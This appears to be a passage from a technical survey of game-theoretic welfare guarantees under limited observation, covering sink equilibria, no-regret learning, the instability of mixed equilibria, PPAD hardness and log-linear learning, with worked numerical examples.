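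For example, suppose ten players can use either a link that costs 9 in total or one that costs 1. If all ten use the expensive link, each pays 0.9, and a player who switched alone would pay 1, so this is an equilibrium even though it costs nine times as much as necessary. Now suppose the players stand in a line and see only those ahead of them. The player at the front sees nobody and chooses the cheap link. The others then have even more reason to choose it, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to use the cheap link.

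No observation graph works this well for every network. Pure equilibria are guaranteed only if the graph has no loops, and with such a graph even the best equilibrium for r players can cost at least about ½ log r times the minimum. But one loop-free graph keeps the cost of the worst equilibrium within log² r times the minimum on all networks. If the designer can choose a different graph for each network, some graph always keeps that cost below 4 times the minimum. This bound is nearly the best possible, because on some networks the worst equilibrium costs at least 4r/(r + 3) times the minimum under any graph.

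A related effect occurs when players are uncertain about each other instead of ignoring each other. *Bayesian Ignorance* (Alon, Emek and colleagues, 2010) compares games in which players have only local information with games in which they know everything. It finds that selfish players do better with less information in some cost-sharing games.

Ignorance helps in these examples because sharing a link makes it cheaper. A player who ignores the others overestimates the cost of an expensive link and avoids it. On a congested road, a player who ignores the others underestimates the delay. Suppose each driver's delay equals the number of drivers on the road. If ten drivers who can't see one another all take the same road, their total delay is 100, compared with 10 if they used separate roads.

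*On Multidimensional Congestion Games* reports bounds by Fotakis and colleagues for congestion games with linear costs, two-way links and players of different weights. If the largest group of players who are all hidden from one another has δ members, the worst pure equilibrium across these games costs between δ(δ + 1) and δ(δ + 2 + √(δ² + 4δ))/2 times the minimum. This ratio is between 2 and about 2.6 with full view, where δ is 1, and between 110 and about 119 when δ is 10.

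## Do players reach a mixed equilibrium, and what is guaranteed if they do not?

Players who keep adapting to one another often never settle at a mixed equilibrium. Welfare may then be higher or lower than at the equilibrium, depending on how they adapt.

In the three-player ring, players who switch one at a time end up cycling through six profiles, each with a welfare of 2, while the mixed equilibrium has an average welfare of 1.75. In each of the six profiles, two of the three players differ from the player they see, so each player perceives an average utility of 2/3 over a full cycle, compared with 1/2 in the mixed equilibrium.

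Suppose all three players start on A and update at the same time. Each sees another player on A and moves to B, then sees another player on B and moves back. They switch together forever, and welfare stays at 1.

From any other starting profile, simultaneous updating makes no difference, because only one player perceives a gain from switching. The bad cycle also ends if one player misses an update while the others switch. The players' actions then no longer all match, and play enters the six-profile cycle and never leaves it.

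### Sink equilibria

*Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005) describes such cycles with a graph that has a point for each pure profile and an arrow for each best-response move by a single player. A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles in which players can get from any profile to any other by following arrows, but no arrow leads out of the set. Every finite game has at least one. A strict pure equilibrium is a sink with a single profile, and the ring's six profiles form a larger one.

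Goemans and colleagues measure welfare in a sink by letting a randomly chosen player move to a best response at each step and taking the long-run average of welfare. The price of sinking is this average in the worst sink divided by the best possible welfare, and it is 1 for the ring.

Goemans and colleagues show that when players do not reach equilibrium in a valid utility game with n players and non-decreasing welfare, the guarantee is between 1/(n + 1) and 1/n. At equilibrium, it is 1/2.

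In a simplified version of their example, ten players each choose between working, which produces 1 unit, and entering a lottery with a single prize of 1.1 units. Each entrant names a number from 1 to 10. To find the winner, we add up these numbers and count that far through the list of entrants, returning to the top whenever we reach the end. Welfare is the total that the players receive.

This is a valid utility game. Each worker adds 1 to welfare, the first lottery entrant adds 1.1, and further entrants add nothing. Welfare is highest, at 10.1, when nine players work and one enters the lottery.

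A player who knows the others' numbers can always pick one that wins. Winning gives 1.1 and working gives 1, so the best response is always to enter the lottery with a winning number. Once every player has moved, all ten are in the lottery and welfare is 1.1, or 11% of the best possible. After that, players keep changing their numbers but never go back to work.

Any mixed equilibrium of this game is far better. A player can guarantee 1 unit by working, so each must expect at least 1 in equilibrium. Expected welfare is therefore at least 10, or 99% of the best possible. A winning number is valuable only to someone who knows which numbers the others have named, and players in a mixed equilibrium don't know that.

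The lower limit of 1/(n + 1) follows from the first part of Vetta's proof. Suppose play is at profile a, and let o be a profile with the highest welfare. If player i moves to a best response, player i then gets at least Uᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ), and welfare is at least as much as player i gets. These utilities add up to at least W(o) − W(a) over all players. Each player is equally likely to move, so expected welfare after the next move is at least

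(W(o) − W(a))/n.

In the long run, average welfare is the same before and after a move. If we call it w, then w ≥ (W(o) − w)/n, which gives w ≥ W(o)/(n + 1).

The guarantee is much better in some games. Goemans and colleagues show that in weighted congestion games with polynomial costs, the average cost in a sink is at most a fixed multiple of the minimum cost. The multiple depends on the degree of the polynomials but not on the number of players. In these games, a player who moves to a best response can do only limited harm to the others.

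If players receive exactly their marginal contributions and see everyone's actions, welfare is a potential function, so the sinks consist of pure equilibria and the guarantee is again 1/2. Goemans and colleagues also show that players get close to this level quickly. Each random best response raises expected welfare by at least (W(o) − 2W(a))/n, so each move multiplies any expected shortfall from half the best welfare by at most 1 − 2/n. With 100 players, 200 moves bring expected welfare to at least 49% of the best possible from any starting profile.

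Reaching a sink can take far longer than reaching good welfare. Some valid utility games have profiles from which every best-response path to a sink is exponentially long.

### When utilities are close to welfare

In *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium*, Konda, Chandan and Marden (2024) look for conditions that rule out bad sinks. Smoothness alone does not rule them out. For any smoothness guarantee below 1, they construct a two-player game that satisfies the guarantee but whose only sink has zero welfare.

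They therefore assume that each player's utility is always within a fraction β of welfare, and that each player always has a single best response. If smoothness would guarantee λ/μ of the best welfare when every player receives W itself, then every sink achieves at least

(λ − 4βn)/μ.

For non-decreasing submodular welfare, λ is 1 and μ is 2. With ten players and β = 1%, the guarantee is (1 − 0.4)/2, or 30%. It falls to zero when β reaches 2.5%.

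The proof also uses the fact that average welfare in a sink doesn't change from one move to the next. Best responses therefore leave welfare unchanged on average, although none lowers the mover's own utility. To compare these two facts, the proof replaces welfare with utility in two places and later utility with welfare in two more. Each replacement introduces an error of at most β times the best welfare for each of the n players, so the four together produce the term 4βn.

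In one of the paper's applications, robots monitor wildlife, each with its own slightly inaccurate estimate of how valuable each area is, so their utilities differ slightly from welfare. Ignoring a player usually causes a larger error. If each player in the ring tries to maximise total welfare but ignores the player it can't see, one of them perceives a welfare of 1 when it is really 2. Then β is 1/2 and the bound is zero, although welfare in the ring's sink is the highest possible.

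Konda and colleagues also consider players who make any move that doesn't lower their utility, not only best responses. Every sink then contains at least one profile that meets the smoothness guarantee. To find it, we let players switch one at a time to their part of the best profile whenever they would gain by it. After at most n switches, nobody would gain from such a switch, which is all the smoothness guarantee requires. In the lottery game, this wider set of moves means a losing entrant could go back to work. But the result doesn't limit how much time play spends at worse profiles.

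### No-regret learning

A player's regret after T rounds is the difference between what the best single action would have earned on average against the others' actual play and what the player in fact earned on average:

regret = the largest value over b of (1/T) × the sum over rounds of [Uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(a)].

A learning rule is no-regret if this becomes zero or less in the long run, whatever the others do. The table shows players' regret in three of the cycles above, using perceived utilities for the ring.

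| Cycle | Average payoff per player | Best fixed action | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, six profiles | 0.67 | 0.5 | −0.17 |
| Ring, all switching together | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lottery with ten players | 0.11 | 1 | 0.89 |

A no-regret player would not stay in either of the last two cycles. *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2008) makes this point about Goemans and colleagues' example. Always moving to a best response guarantees a player nothing, because the others may move before the player benefits.

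A common no-regret rule is multiplicative weights. The player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned, and chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to a constant times its total. If the constant is 0.5 and A is 3 points ahead of B, the player is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely to choose A as B. With a suitable constant, average regret over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds.

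Suppose we record the action profile from each round and then draw one at random. A player's regret is the most they would gain on average by committing to one fixed action against this draw. If nobody has positive regret, nobody can gain this way, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. More generally, *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) states that average play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium whose error equals the largest average regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) shows that average play approaches the stricter correlated equilibria if players also have no regret about replacing one of their actions with another every time they played it.

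Welfare bounds proved by smoothness therefore hold on average over time, even if play never converges. If each of n players in a valid utility game with non-decreasing welfare has an average regret of at most ε, average welfare is at least (W(o) − nε)/2.

Blum and colleagues show that the guarantee of 1/2 holds even if we add any number of players who behave arbitrarily. Vetta's proof requires the equilibrium condition only for the players whose actions in the best profile it uses. The other players don't invalidate the proof, because adding a player's action never lowers welfare.

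The ring has a better guarantee. At least one of the two fixed strategies, always choosing A or always choosing B, gives a player an average perceived utility of at least 1/2, so three players without regret must average at least 3/2 in total. Their perceived utilities add up to 2 when they are split and 0 when they are all on the same resource. They must therefore be split at least three-quarters of the time, which gives an average welfare of at least 1.75. The mixed equilibrium gives the lowest average welfare that no-regret players can have in the ring, and the six-profile cycle gives the highest.

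#### What players need to know

Only some of these learning rules require players to know everyone's past decisions, though Konda and colleagues make this objection to the rules in general. Blum and colleagues point out that others, called bandit algorithms, achieve low regret with very limited feedback. A player using one needs to know only the payoff they received in each round.

Players who can't see one another and learn from perceived utilities approach the coarse correlated equilibria of the perceived game, where the guarantee may be as low as 1/(1 + t) for t information groups. But if each player finds out their true payoff after every round, a bandit algorithm leads them to the coarse correlated equilibria of the true game. The guarantee is then 1/2 for every observation graph, even if nobody sees another player's action. This takes many rounds, so it doesn't help with a single rescue.

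#### What low regret does not guarantee

Konda and colleagues also object that only average play converges, and that play in a given round may be quite different from the average. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) add in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* that some coarse correlated equilibria use only strictly dominated actions, which no rational player would choose.

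The guarantee can also be weaker than at a mixed equilibrium if welfare isn't a sum over players or sites. Suppose 100 players each choose one of 100 machines, and the group cares only about the busiest one. If everyone chooses at random, which is a mixed equilibrium, the busiest machine has about four users on average.

Now suppose that in every round ten randomly chosen players all use one random machine, while the other 90 get a machine each. A player's average cost is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. A player who always used the same machine would share it with 0.99 others on average, at a cost of 1.99. Nobody has any regret, but the busiest machine always has ten users when it could have one. Blum and colleagues prove that with n machines, the ratio of the busiest machine's load to the lowest achievable can be of the order of √n, much higher than at any mixed equilibrium.

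### Why learning moves away from mixed equilibria

Low regret therefore protects average welfare in many games, but it doesn't lead players to a mixed equilibrium. Flokas and colleagues show that follow the regularised leader, a standard family of no-regret rules that includes multiplicative weights, can't reliably lead players to one in any game. Under these rules, each player adds up what every action would have earned so far, then chooses the mixed strategy with the highest expected total after subtracting a penalty for relying on a few actions.

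An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if players who start close to it stay close and converge to it. Flokas and colleagues prove that under these rules, in continuous time, only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable. Earlier work had shown that every strict equilibrium is asymptotically stable, so the two properties are equivalent. A strict equilibrium is always pure, so an equilibrium cannot be asymptotically stable if any player randomises.

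The proof uses the running totals instead of the probabilities. What an action would earn depends only on what the other players do, so a player's own totals don't directly affect how fast they grow. As a result, when a small cloud of possible starting totals moves according to the learning rule, it may stretch and bend, but its volume never changes.

If an equilibrium in which everyone uses all their actions were asymptotically stable, the cloud around it would have to shrink towards a single point, ignoring changes that raise all of a player's totals equally. The cloud can't do this if its volume stays the same. At a strict pure equilibrium, the gap between the totals for the best actions and the rest grows without limit, so the probabilities can converge even though the totals don't. Flokas and colleagues extend the argument to equilibria in which players use only some of their actions.

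In matching pennies, the players' probabilities circle the equilibrium without getting closer when the players update continuously, and spiral outwards when they update in separate rounds. Each player's average strategy still approaches probability 1/2 on heads and 1/2 on tails, because the averages of no-regret play approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

In the ring, the mixed equilibrium attracts play from some directions and repels it in others. If all three players choose A with the same probability, slightly above 1/2, they return to 1/2 together. Any difference between their probabilities grows, and play spirals out towards the six-profile cycle.

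We can see what happens there with a simpler rule, where each player uses whichever resource has the higher perceived total so far. After a player switches, their new resource builds up a lead until the player they see switches too. The lead then shrinks at the same rate, so it takes as long to disappear as it took to build up. Each wait between switches is therefore the sum of the previous two, for example 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 minutes. The players never stop switching, but they switch less and less often, and welfare stays at 2.

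Flokas and colleagues conclude that societies whose games have no pure equilibrium do not stabilise by themselves. As the ring shows, this instability need not be bad for welfare.

They also prove that for rules such as multiplicative weights, any asymptotically stable set of strategies contains at least one pure profile. This suggests a link with sink equilibria, and researchers had conjectured that sinks and the attractors of learning match one to one. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) show in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* that the conjecture is false in general but true if the sinks have a property called pseudoconvexity, which covers the earlier cases of zero-sum games and potential games.

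### How hard it is to compute a mixed equilibrium

Some other learning rule might do better, but any rule has limits. Flokas and colleagues cite a result by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that no rule of this kind converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game if players don't use information about one another's payoffs. Finding a mixed equilibrium is also PPAD-complete, which limits how quickly a rule can reach one.

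PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution. Each can be stated as a search through a huge but finite collection of points joined by arrows, where each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. If we know a point where a path starts, that path must end somewhere, so there is at least one other endpoint, and the problem is to find one. A short program computes the neighbours of any point, but the path may be exponentially long, so following it may take far too much time.

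The colouring proof of Brouwer's theorem has this structure. We can think of the small triangles as rooms, where a side is a door if its two ends have a particular pair of colours. No room has more than two doors, and a room with exactly one has corners of all three colours. If we enter from outside and keep walking through new doors, we end up either in a three-coloured room or back outside. The colouring of the boundary ensures that at least one entrance leads to a three-coloured room. Greater precision requires smaller triangles, and the number of rooms grows exponentially with the number of digits of precision.

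Finding a mixed equilibrium is a problem in the complexity class PPAD because Nash's proof relies on Brouwer's theorem. With three or more players, the task is to find a close approximation, since the exact probabilities may be irrational. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that every problem in PPAD can be rewritten as finding an equilibrium. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this result to two-player games. A fast method for finding equilibria in all games would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly.

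A mixed equilibrium always exists, though finding one may still be hard. For pure equilibria, even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* points out that if simple learning rules always led players to a Nash equilibrium quickly, we could compute one quickly by simulating the players. So unless every problem in PPAD has a fast solution, there are games in which players using such rules take a very long time to reach a Nash equilibrium or never reach one. By contrast, simulating no-regret players quickly finds a good approximation to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

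### Bad equilibria are easy to leave

If players do reach an equilibrium, a little randomness may help them leave it when welfare is low. Seaton and Brown, in *All Stable Equilibria Have Improved Performance Guarantees in Submodular Maximization*, study valid utility games with k blind players. They take the worst pure equilibrium and ask how much perceived utility these players would lose in total by switching to their parts of the best profile. Dividing this loss by welfare at the equilibrium gives the game's payoff stability S, which lies between 0 and k. The equilibrium then achieves at least

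1/(2 + k − S)

of the best welfare. With marginal contributions, the guarantee is the smaller of 1/2 and 1/(1 + k − S).

In their example, three blind players and one other player can all go to a central site worth 1, and each blind player also has a private site worth 0.95. All four go to the central site, so welfare is 1 out of a possible 3.85. Each blind player would lose 0.05 by switching to the private site, so S is 0.15 and the bound of 1/(4 − 0.15) is exact.

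If the private sites were worth 0.5 instead, S would be 1.5 and the equilibrium would achieve 1/2.5, or 40%, of the best welfare. The ratio would improve only because the best welfare would fall to 2.5. Welfare at the equilibrium would still be 1.

Similar reasoning applies when everyone is visible. Vetta's proof shows that if each player separately switched from an equilibrium a to their part of o, their losses would total at most 2W(a) − W(o). If the equilibrium has only half the best welfare, this bound is zero, so no player would lose anything by switching. *ABRA* (2026) uses this kind of instability to design a learning rule that cannot converge to low-quality equilibria when there are two players with marginal contribution utilities.

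Seaton and Brown suggest log-linear learning, in which a randomly chosen player picks each action with probability proportional to e^(U/T), where U is the action's perceived utility and T is a "temperature". At a low temperature the player almost always chooses a best response, while at a high one all actions are about equally likely.

One simulated game had ten blind players, private sites worth 0.9 and some additional actions worth nothing. At low temperatures, average welfare was about 10% of the best possible, as at the equilibrium. At a moderate temperature it rose to about 46%, because blind players often chose their private sites. At higher temperatures it fell again because they chose the worthless actions more often.

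The best temperature depends on the game. Hill and colleagues prove that every game has a temperature that gives nearly optimal welfare when communication works and some welfare when it fails. But no rule for choosing the temperature guarantees a fixed fraction of the best possible welfare after a failure in all games.

### Guarantees for learning when actions are hidden

Singh and Brown argue that when some players can't see others, studying the long-run behavior of learning may be more useful than studying pure equilibria. Researchers usually focus on pure equilibria because players in a potential game will reach one. With hidden actions, there may be no potential and no pure equilibrium to reach.

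One guarantee of this kind follows from Goemans and colleagues' argument, although they considered only players who see everyone's actions. Suppose players in a valid utility game with non-decreasing welfare take turns at random, each moving to the action with the highest perceived utility. As in the bounds for hidden actions, no player's perceived utility exceeds the actual welfare, and the perceived utilities when each player switches alone to their action in o add up to at least W(o) − W(a). The rest of the argument is unchanged.

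Average welfare in every sink is therefore at least 1/(n + 1) of the best possible, whatever the observation graph and whether or not a pure equilibrium exists. The lottery game shows that this bound can't be much higher even when players see every action, so hiding actions does little to lower the worst-case guarantee for best responses. No-regret players who learn from perceived utilities have a guarantee of 1/(1 + t), which is higher whenever some players share the same view.
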